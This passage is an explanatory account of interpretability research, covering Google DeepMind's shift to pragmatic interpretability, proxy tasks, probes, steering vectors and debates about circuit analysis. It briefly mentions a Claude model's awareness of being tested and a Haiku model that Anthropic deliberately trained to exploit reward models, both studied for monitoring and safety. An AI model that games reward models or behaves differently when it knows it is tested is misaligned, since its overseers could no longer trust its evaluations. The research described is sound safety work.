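Nanda's team at DeepMind eventually gave up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, summarised the change in Nanda's view of the field as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published later that year, the team said it now tries to solve problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the problem researchers care about.

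The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, or training a probe (a small classifier that detects a property from the activations). Researchers should turn to more complex methods only when these fail. Google DeepMind still allows exploration out of curiosity, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the findings are useful. Nanda's talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example from Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, in which simple activation steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations) did better than more complex methods.

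This policy avoids several of the problems with circuits. A probe that detects harmful requests can be tested on new requests, whether or not its designers' explanation of it is right. But a good score on a proxy task need not reflect any understanding, and a probe that relies on an accidental clue could fail when circumstances change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach appealing but "quietly broken". A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, would be useful. These examples are less helpful for deciding which exploratory projects to fund, since most will not lead to breakthroughs.

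Interpretability work in 2026 includes both approaches. Anthropic has continued to refine attribution graphs, for example by testing which of several similar features changes an answer. Many of the other tools read or change a model's internal state. They include probes, steering vectors, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and autoencoders that translate activations into English. These tools can reveal that a model represents something, such as the fact that it is being tested, without showing how the model computed that information or what it does with it. This may be enough for a developer who wants to monitor the model.

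There is little evidence so far that circuits do better than these simpler tools on practical problems. The clearest success is the repair of the biased classifier. After retraining, the repaired classifier outperformed the simpler word-list method, but the repair did not use the connections between features. The version of Haiku that Anthropic trained to exploit reward models is a better argument for tracing connections, because suppressing features alone would have pointed to the wrong main cause of its answer about soup. In both cases, however, the researchers had introduced the fault themselves and knew roughly what to look for.
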